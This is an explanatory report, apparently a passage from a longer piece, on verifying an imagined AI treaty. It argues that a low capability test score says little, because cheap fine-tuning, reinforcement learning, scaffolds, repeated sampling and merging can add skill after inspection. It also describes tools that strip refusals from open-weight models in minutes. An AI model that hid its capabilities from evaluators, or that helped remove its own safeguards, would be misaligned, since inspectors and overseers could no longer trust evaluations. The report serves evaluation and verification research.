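Whether a cheap modification can give a model a capability is an empirical question, and the answer varies by skill. Someone could accept that a few examples bring out arithmetic but deny that spending $50,000 would make a model competent at breaking into networks. They may be right if the skill depends on scarce data or a lot of practice.

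The premise is only about some skills, so showing that this particular party could cross this particular line requires evidence about T. The premise does establish that the inspector can't stop at the score. As long as some skills are cheap to add and the inspector can't tell which from the score, the inspector has to find out what adding T would cost. If a good study found that getting the declared model to 50% would cost $40 million, the argument would fail for T at any small budget. The reassurance would then come from the cost study, with little contribution from the 12% score.

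*Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how developers could justify a claim that a system is safe, requires those who argue that a system can't do a dangerous task to show that it fails stand-in tasks even after they have fine-tuned it to do them. It also acknowledges that the assumptions behind this kind of fine-tuning are poorly understood, and that people could deliberately modify a system to give it dangerous capabilities.

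The threshold for counting a capability as present also matters. Raising a model's success rate from 12% to 50% may be cheap even if raising it to 95% is not. Drafters could set the threshold at 95% to make the premise false, but the treaty would then permit a model that succeeds on nine tasks out of ten.

The party can also benefit from chance differences between training runs. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took a version that began at 13.5% and trained it sixteen times with random rewards. The average gain was only 4.5 percentage points, but the best run finished at 80%. An inspector who tried the method once would most likely have concluded that it hardly works. A party that wants the skill needs only one good run, so if its budget covers sixteen attempts, it can keep the best one.

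### After the inspectors leave

Weights can be guarded. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of everything that happens inside. They also describe tamper-evident records of each change to a model, which would let an inspector check whether the deployed model is a slightly changed version of the tested one. Developers often change models between outside testing and release, so these records would be useful even if everyone were honest.

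If the guards held every copy of the model and saw every change to it, the party could not modify it in secret, and the argument would fail. The certificate would then be reasonable, but it would depend on the guards' control of the model as well as on the test.

The guards would also have to recognise a forbidden change when they saw one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI work by the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who describe dual-use technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how deeply a technology is woven into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Missiles in silos are large, stationary and easy to recognise. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

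Arms control negotiators once had the same problem with rockets. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles, when Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both space and missile sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

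Fine-tuning looks much more like the fermenter. A run that teaches a model to find holes in a company's own software uses the same chips and training code, and probably much of the same data, as a run that teaches it to break into other people's. To tell them apart, guards would have to read the training data and test the finished model, but the same data centre may also be doing commercial, military and intelligence work. Daley expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads a party to restrict access, the restriction leaves doubt, and the doubt produces demands for more access.

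Weights are also harder to guard than uranium. An inspector can measure the uranium at a plant and check later whether any is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. If the developer has already published the weights, guarding them is no longer possible.

Custody of the weights also doesn't prevent changes that leave the weights untouched. The party can add scaffolding, or let the model use more computing power while it answers, which Daley notes can bring new capabilities without a new training run. The other parties might still notice the results. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence services could often spot a powerful AI system at work in an economy or an army, but that its use in AI development or cyber operations may be difficult to detect. T measures the skill needed for cyber operations.

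### Weak evidence is still evidence

The 12% still has some value as evidence. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failure to elicit a capability does not, on its own, provide strong evidence of its absence, which is a much milder claim than saying it provides no evidence.

A hypothetical calculation makes the difference clear. Before the test, the inspectors think there is a 50% chance that the skill is reachable within the stated budget. They expect a model with a reachable skill to pass the inspection, meaning that it scores below the line, 90% of the time, because the skill usually won't appear until someone modifies the model. They expect a model whose skill is out of reach to pass 99% of the time. The declared model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the skill is reachable is now:

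(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

The pass lowered the inspectors' estimate from 50% to 48%, which is the right direction but hardly enough to act on. A failed inspection would have raised it to 91%. So a test that is very informative when it finds the skill can be nearly uninformative when it doesn't.

Repeating the test won't fix this, because the same unmodified model will give much the same result each time. The passes are therefore not independent evidence. If they were, ten of them would bring the figure down to 28%.

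Fine-tuning the model as part of the inspection would improve the test. If only 20% of models with a reachable skill still passed, one pass would lower the chance that the skill is reachable from 50% to about 17%. Lowering it to 5% would require a test that catches nearly 95% of models with a reachable skill. All of these rates are invented, and the disagreement over low scorers is about the 90% pass rate for the ordinary test. If models with a reachable skill usually showed it before modification, far fewer of them would pass, and passing an ordinary test would be much stronger evidence that the skill is out of reach.

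How low the figure must be before anyone signs a certificate is a political question, not a technical one. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no seismologist had worked out either number. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

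"We will not prove the negative," Daley writes of AI agreements. He thinks they should be designed to detect serious cheating early enough for the other side to respond. He also warns that opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify it. Opponents could misuse the five-step argument in this way. The argument rules out a certificate based on a score alone, but the parties can still accept a risk they have estimated and written down.

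### An untrained network could learn it too

An obvious objection is that the argument proves too much. An untrained network scores at chance on T, but after the inspection its owner could, with enough money and data, train it to break into computers. By the same reasoning, no inspector could certify that a file of random numbers, or even a blank hard drive, lacks the skill.

The objection works against any version of the argument, or any clause, that leaves out the budget. The claim has to be about cost, specifically how much of it a party saves by starting from this model.

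Let C(M) be the lowest cost of getting from model M to 50% on T, in dollars for simplicity, and let C₀ be the cost of getting there from an untrained network:

saving from M = C₀ − C(M)

Suppose C₀ is $50 million. An untrained network saves its owner nothing. The declared model needs only $10,000 of fine-tuning, which saves its owner $49.99 million, so by cost the owner has already done 99.98% of the work. A clause with a $50,000 budget would forbid the declared model but allow the untrained network.

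Mao and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The early versions barely improved, even when the training rewarded correct answers, while later versions improved a lot. All the versions had the same design and number of parameters, so the early ones had as much room for the skill in their weights, but they lacked the general training that made it easy to add to the later ones.

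C₀ isn't always the right comparison, though. If anyone can download a model that reaches 50% on T after $12,000 of fine-tuning, the declared model saves its owner only $2,000, and destroying it would hardly slow them down. A treaty meant to keep the skill out of reach would have to deal with the public model first.

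## How much skill cheap fine-tuning adds

Whether the party in the imaginary treaty could get its declared model from 12% to 50% for $10,000 depends on what fine-tuning costs and how much it improves the model. The computing cost is easy to work out, but the improvement is harder to predict because fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing, bring out a skill it already has, or teach it a new one, and these need very different amounts of data and effort.

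### Low-rank adaptation

A language model consists of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by several large matrices of weights. In a model with a width of 8,192, a typical matrix W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes about 67 million weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes as one of the most popular ways to fine-tune with few parameters, freezes W and adds a correction:

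W′ = W + AB

A has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product is as large as W, so it can change every weight in W, but training only sets 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the 67 million in W. The 16 is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated corrections. One of the two matrices usually starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from the unchanged model.

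*How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports how many parameters LoRA trains for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters. LoRA trains about 2.5 million at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32, and the rank 32 total is about 1% of the model's size.

The saving often comes with little loss in performance. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks, and in most situations that arise after pre-training. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different mathematical structure.

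LoRA mostly saves memory. Training software stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, so adjusting fewer weights requires fewer chips. LoRA saves less computation, because the data still has to pass through the whole model. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning.

### What a run costs

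A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Two run the model forwards, two pass the error back through the layers, and two calculate how to change each weight. LoRA skips most of the last two, which explains the 67% figure.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, for example 1,000 long worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each:

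6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

If the model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that training. The fine-tuning adds less than a millionth of that.

If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated peak, and rents for $3 an hour, the fine-tuning run takes 2.9 GPU-hours and costs about $9. The model is too big for one chip's memory, but a machine with eight chips would finish in 22 minutes. On the same assumptions, the original training takes 4.4 million GPU-hours and costs $13 million. Even if the chip were half as fast and twice as expensive to rent, the fine-tuning would cost only about $35.

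A party could do this run about 2,400 times before reaching 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval.

The $9 pays for one run of a working recipe on data already prepared. It leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the data itself, which will often cost much more than the chips. Still, $10,000 would pay for about 1,100 such runs, so the party in the treaty could afford to fail many times.

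### Removing refusals

Removing refusals is probably the cheapest change. In 2026, Financial Times journalists used a free tool to strip them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The tool's creator told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

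WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from the same year, found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that had been altered by the same general method. There were about 600 in 2024. The head of an AI security company told NPR that a laptop costing around $400 could run the tool.

These numbers show that the change is easy and popular, but not that the altered models gained any skill. The testers checked whether the models responded to requests that the originals had refused, and neither report gives skill test scores from before and after the change. An altered model may answer a difficult question confidently and get it wrong. The counts are also a poor measure of how many people are involved, since one person can download many models. The 3,500 and the 13 million are the toolmaker's own figures.

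How much refusals matter for a test score depends on how often the model refuses:

score = share of questions attempted × accuracy on those questions

Suppose the declared model declined 80% of the questions on T and still scored 12%. It must have been right on 60% of the questions it attempted. If it would do equally well on the questions it declined, removing the refusals would raise its score to 60%, well over the treaty's threshold. But if the model attempted every question and scored 12%, removing refusals would not raise its score.

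The method needs access to the weights, so outsiders can't easily use it on proprietary models such as Claude, but a treaty party can use it on its own models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this onerous. An inspector therefore shouldn't count a model's refusals to answer in the party's favor.

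### A thousand worked solutions

To find out whether fine-tuning adds skill, a study has to score the same model before and after. Much of the public evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, wanted to know how few examples it takes to train an ordinary model to reason at length through hard problems. They collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They then cut the set to 1,000, mostly by removing questions that were badly formatted or that Qwen models could already solve, and by picking from 50 subject areas with a preference for long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $21 at $3 per GPU-hour.

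They also used a trick that needs no training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which made the model continue and sometimes correct itself.

| | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
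| With forced extra reasoning as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50% means 15 correct answers instead of 8. That's a big improvement, but either score could easily shift by a few problems. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and reached 53.3%, which isn't distinguishable from the result with 1,000.

Muennighoff and colleagues think the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training, and that the fine-tuning "just activates it". A later work, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), goes further and says the result reveals that reasoning is latent in the pre-trained weights. The experiment doesn't quite prove that, because the examples came from Gemini, a stronger model, and some of the gain could be skill copied from it.

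The error rate in the 1,000 worked solutions favours the latent explanation. A grading model judged only 53.6% of them correct, which would make them a poor source of mathematical facts. It seems more likely that the model learned to work at length and check itself, using mathematics it already had.

The choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on a thousand chosen at random from the solutions that passed the quality check gave 36.7% on AIME, while training on a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, the same as the original model. So the $21 of chip time improved the model only because researchers had put effort into the data and had a stronger model to write it.

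### Thirteen trained numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reduced the number of trained parameters instead of the number of examples. Even at its lowest rank, LoRA trains millions of parameters. The paper's method, TinyLoRA, creates a few fixed corrections for each weight matrix by randomly recombining the matrix's main components, then trains only how much of each correction to add. All the layers can share these amounts, so TinyLoRA can train as few as one parameter.

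Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised its score to 91% by training 13 parameters and to 95% by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

The 76% baseline needs some caution. In another comparison in the same paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%. That would make the gain less than 4 points instead of 15. The improvement on harder tests is more convincing:

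| Numbers trained | Average of six maths tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 16.0% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 16.7% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 20.0% |

Thirteen numbers at two bytes each are 26 bytes, about as much as a 26-letter phrase and far too little to hold a mathematics course. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, particularly towards longer answers. This fits the earlier work on excess description length, which found that eliciting a skill takes far less information than teaching it.

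They also suggest why reinforcement learning needs to change so few parameters. A worked solution contains thousands of details, and training a model to imitate it doesn't separate the details that matter from the rest. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is about exactly what the trainer wants.

The GSM8K run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. If every attempt had run to the limit of 4,096 tokens, training would have taken about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, and generating the text would have added about a third. At the earlier rates, that is 16 GPU-hours and about $50, although chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. The researchers also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, for a total of 21 runs for each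 number of parameters.

The result may not carry over to every model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to get close to their full fine-tuned score. If that trend continues, the leading models would be the easiest to adjust this way, but the experiments covered only mathematics and much smaller models.

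### Does reinforcement learning create skill or sharpen it?

Researchers on both sides of this dispute mostly rely on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average single-attempt score rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one still solves only A, so the training narrowed what the model could do even though it made the model much more useful.

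In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, longer training raised the one-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

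A model given many attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' skills come from the original model and stay within its limits.

Smaller studies since then have found similar results. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt score of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the original model solved all of them when given 64 attempts at each. The paper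 adds that longer training can produce modest new reasoning ability.

#### Problems just out of reach

The strongest reply is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025; a different Yue). Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial model was pre-trained on, so it's hard to say what counts as new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. The pre-training problems needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted only if every step was correct.

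On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved the one-attempt score but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, it improved pass@128 by up to 42% when the training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original models could solve occasionally. Training on easy problems, or on ones far too hard, didn't give the same benefit. Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the two sides had been testing different things, since the studies that found no new skill used subjects that pre-training had already covered heavily.

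The models had only 100 million parameters and the problems were artificial, but two papers with more realistic setups offer some support. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model saved during pre-training, and both its one-attempt score and pass@32 rose. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised only the one-attempt score. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters and found that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while the one-attempt score kept climbing.

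Even these results are open to interpretation. *Ring-Zero* describes the early phase both as expanding what the model can do and as unlocking dormant abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes, much like Zhang, Neubig and Yue, that training sharpens skills where the model already succeeds and may create new ones near the edge of its competence. The current evidence seems to support this view.

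#### Borrowing one word in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a model's answers the gain from reinforcement learning arises. They took a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 10.0% on 120 AIME problems and a version trained with reinforcement learning that scored 19.3%. They then had the original model generate the answers, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed.

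The original and trained models together scored 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the gain from training, though the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2%. That word contains no mathematics, so a good part of the gain apparently came from starting the answer in a more useful way.

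The rest is harder to explain as style. Rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit of the later choices. A method that sharpens the original model's preferences without training didn't either, and it gave no consistent improvement on AIME. So even if the original model could do nearly all of the work, it chose poorly at a few important points, and the training corrected those choices.

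#### What the dispute means for the treaty

Sharpening alone could put the party over the treaty's limit if T allows the model only one attempt per task. Whether reinforcement learning mostly sharpens matters more for predicting how far cheap training can go. If it does, a model that never succeeds in a thousand attempts is unlikely to become good after a short run, and an inspector could learn something by having the model make those attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that models with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards.

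But this would be a warning sign, not an upper limit. Training at the edge of a model's competence can extend that competence, and training it to imitate a stronger model can extend it further. Yue and colleagues tested a model that had learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. It clearly outperformed its original version at every number of attempts they tried. Anyone who can get worked solutions from a stronger model isn't limited to what their own model can occasionally do.

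### What limits cheap gains

Reinforcement learning usually compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. With 16 attempts per problem, as *Ring-Zero* used, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets at least one success on only 1.6% of problems, while a model that succeeds once in twenty gets one on 56%. Training can start with easier problems, but that requires a supply of problems at the right level and a reliable way to check the answers. Mathematics and programming have both. Training a skill this way would cost far more if an expert had to judge each attempt.

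Fine-tuning by imitation requires good examples. Muennighoff and colleagues could ask Gemini for 59,000 solutions because developers let their models do mathematics. Anyone who wants examples of network intrusion has to find a capable model that won't refuse to write them, or experts who are able and willing to. This is a serious obstacle for most people, but a government with its own specialists may already have what it needs.

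Missing background knowledge also limits what fine-tuning can add. In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the share of pre-training data that put the word problems in a new setting, using only the simplest examples. When the share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning did not carry the models' skills over to the new setting. At 1%, it did, even on the hardest problems. *Ring-Zero* likewise says that reinforcement learning can't invent mathematical concepts absent from pre-training, but this is an opinion that the paper doesn't test.

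Someone can fill such a gap with more ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue did this, keeping the total compute the same, their models did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than with reinforcement learning alone. On the earlier assumptions, training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens about a subject would cost roughly $900. That cost is unlikely to stop anyone who can get the knowledge in written form, but no amount of computing will replace knowledge that exists only in a few people's heads or in classified files.

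The original model's general ability also limits how much training can improve it. *Ring-Zero* applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. The smaller model reached 71.7% on AIME 2024 after 5,200 training steps, while the larger one reached 89.1% after 3,600. Neither experiment was cheap. The work used 320 H200 chips, which would cost about $23,000 a day even at $3 an hour each.

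Leading models have less to gain from these particular recipes, because their developers have already trained them to reason. *Ring-Zero* lists several at 95% or more on AIME 2026, so they can hardly improve on that test. An inspector needs to know how much fine-tuning could improve skills that a developer has neglected or suppressed, and the mathematics studies are only indirect evidence of that.

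These studies are an especially weak guide to long tasks, because they mostly tested problems that a model can solve in one written answer. Breaking into a network can take dozens of dependent steps. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task in only 8% of attempts. Raising its reliability to 99% per step would bring that to about 60%, so a fairly small improvement could move it past the treaty's threshold. None of the studies shows that a cheap fine-tuning run can produce that improvement on a long task.

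Practice on long tasks also costs more. The GSM8K run by Morris and colleagues used 90,000 attempts, each a short piece of text. If each attempt were instead an hour of work on a simulated network, they would take 90,000 hours of machine time. The party could finish sooner by running many attempts at once, but it would still pay for all of them.

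## What tools, merging and combinations of models add

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the party in the treaty can also raise its score on T without changing the declared file. The hash would still match and the signed test result would still be genuine, but the party could score much higher than the reported 12%.

### How a fixed model can score higher

A language model only produces text. To give it a tool, a developer describes the tool in the prompt, along with a format for requesting it. A program checks the output for requests in that format, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can then get the right answer, because a calculator does the arithmetic.

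Scaffolding puts this exchange in a loop, so the model can take hundreds of steps on one task. The software can also store notes, summarise the history when it gets too long for the prompt, and start more copies of the model to check the work. Many recent papers call this software a harness.

Repeated sampling means letting the model attempt the same task more than once. Suppose the declared model has a 12% chance of solving each task in T on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.88ⁿ, which is 54% for six attempts and 92% for twenty. Six attempts would take the model over the treaty's line. If the model instead always solved the same 12% of the tasks and never solved the others, extra attempts would add nothing. A test with one attempt per task gives 12% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

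Someone who makes many attempts also has to pick out the right one. In programming, automatic tests can do this. Someone breaking into a network can see whether an attempt worked, although failures may alert the defenders. When the answers can't be checked, a common method is to take the most frequent one. If the model is right 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a vote among a hundred answers will almost always be right, but it will usually be wrong if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time.

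### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare these techniques, because each one helps on different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Tom Davidson and colleagues, proposed a common unit in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, and measure its score without the technique and then with it. Next, estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the technique. Then:

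CEG = C′ / C

A technique with a CEG of 5 is worth as much, on that test, as five times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues mostly searched published papers for cases where a small model using a technique beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to rate solutions, chose the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had been through ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was at least 26. Training the rater took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but producing each answer then took about 200 times as much compute.

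Most of the techniques in the survey had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning, where needed, typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The gains were often narrow. A model that had learned to use several tools had a CEG above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but didn't improve noticeably at translation, even though one of the tools was a translator.

The individual CEG figures are rough. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well, and some of the larger models in the comparisons were poorly trained for their size, which inflates the CEG. The CEG can also be high only because extra training compute wasn't helping on that test. For one combination of techniques, extrapolating from a few data points gave a CEG of 1.2 million on difficult mathematics, which Davidson and colleagues themselves found implausible.

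The unit is also undefined for tasks that no model can do without tools, because there is no C′ to estimate. That rules out most long tasks done by agents, probably including those in T. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train their models to reason step by step, so the score an inspector measures already reflects some techniques that had to be added to those older models.

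### What more tokens and better scaffolds add now

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They used the same simple scaffold for every model, which summarised long histories and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The gains below are averages across the models, in percentage points.

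| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

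The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and results differed a lot between models on both tests with large gains. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In half of the runs, the model was not told which submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in those runs, success rates fell on most tests.

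The results closest to T come from 71 hacking exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Ten models attempted them with up to 50 million tokens per run, and all ten were still improving at that limit. So even with the weights and scaffold fixed, the evaluators hadn't found the models' highest scores. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, a full run costs $100. An inspector who stopped at one million tokens would spend only $2 per run, but could badly underestimate the model.

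The evidence on scaffolds is less consistent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. If the legal limit were 50%, the same weights would be legal with the standard scaffold and illegal with Claude Code. But on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of the same kind, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the same model scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

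*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three newer models on 642 tasks, each with three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model for 2.7%, and the task for 32%. The scaffold made more difference to token use. One model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

All three of those scaffolds gave the models working tools, so the result doesn't show how the models would do without any. The gap between poor and good conditions can be much wider. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Recent models probably need less help with programming, which their developers train them for heavily.

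An inspector can't assume that the same holds for T. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on which models are best, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for a test of reproducing scientific results and 0.15 for a test of using websites, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

Scaffolding also has limits when the model is weak. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) used one small model in three roles: doing the work, summarising the history and correcting mistakes. This roughly doubled its score on a test of everyday computer tasks, but only to 8.9%.

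### When part of the skill is in the code

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for a weaker one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The test questions were about what other people believe, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out. Each builder model saw 195 sample questions with answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

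Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9%. With scaffolds built by eleven builder configurations, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76.3% over 57 runs, and its best run reached 91.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger target, gained less, rising from 76.1% to 87.1%. Its average score fell slightly on two of the four tests.

Much of the improvement came from giving the model less to do. The scaffolds sorted questions by type and forced answers into the right format, and about half of them included ordinary code that used fixed rules to work out some answers. On one of the four tests, the best scaffolds contained rules that answered every question, so the skill was at least as much in the code as in the weights. Under the treaty, a party could therefore keep its 12% model and have another model write the missing part of the skill as a program, which nobody would think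 to test as an AI model.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why a scaffold can add ability as well as bring out existing ability. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in a short answer, and a scaffold can run a search that needs more. In the paper's experiments, models were trained to match a scaffolded model without using the scaffold. Those of the same size fell short, while larger models, or ones that reasoned at greater length, narrowed or closed the gap. The proof depends on a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory. If that assumption holds, an inspector who fine-tunes the bare model could still miss what the same model can do in a good scaffold.

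Prompts may also replace some fine-tuning. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, claims to prove that a model with the fine-tuning examples in its prompt can approximate the fine-tuned model. This is weak support for the idea, because the proof assumes unlimited computation and also assumes that the model can infer the task from the examples, which is most of what needs proving.

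### Merging a Japanese model with two mathematics models

Merging does change the weights. The simplest method to explain is task arithmetic. Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. Subtract the base model's weights from those of a version that someone has fine-tuned for a task, then add some multiple λ of the difference to another model made from the same base:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

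θ(new) = θ(other) + λτ

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 after fine-tuning on mathematics and 0.45 in a version fine-tuned on Japanese. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the weight by 0.20. With λ at 0.5, merging adds half of that increase to the Japanese version's weight, giving 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. Repeating this for billions of weights takes very little computation. Merging can work because both models started from the same base model, so if neither has moved far from it, a given weight still has a similar function in each.

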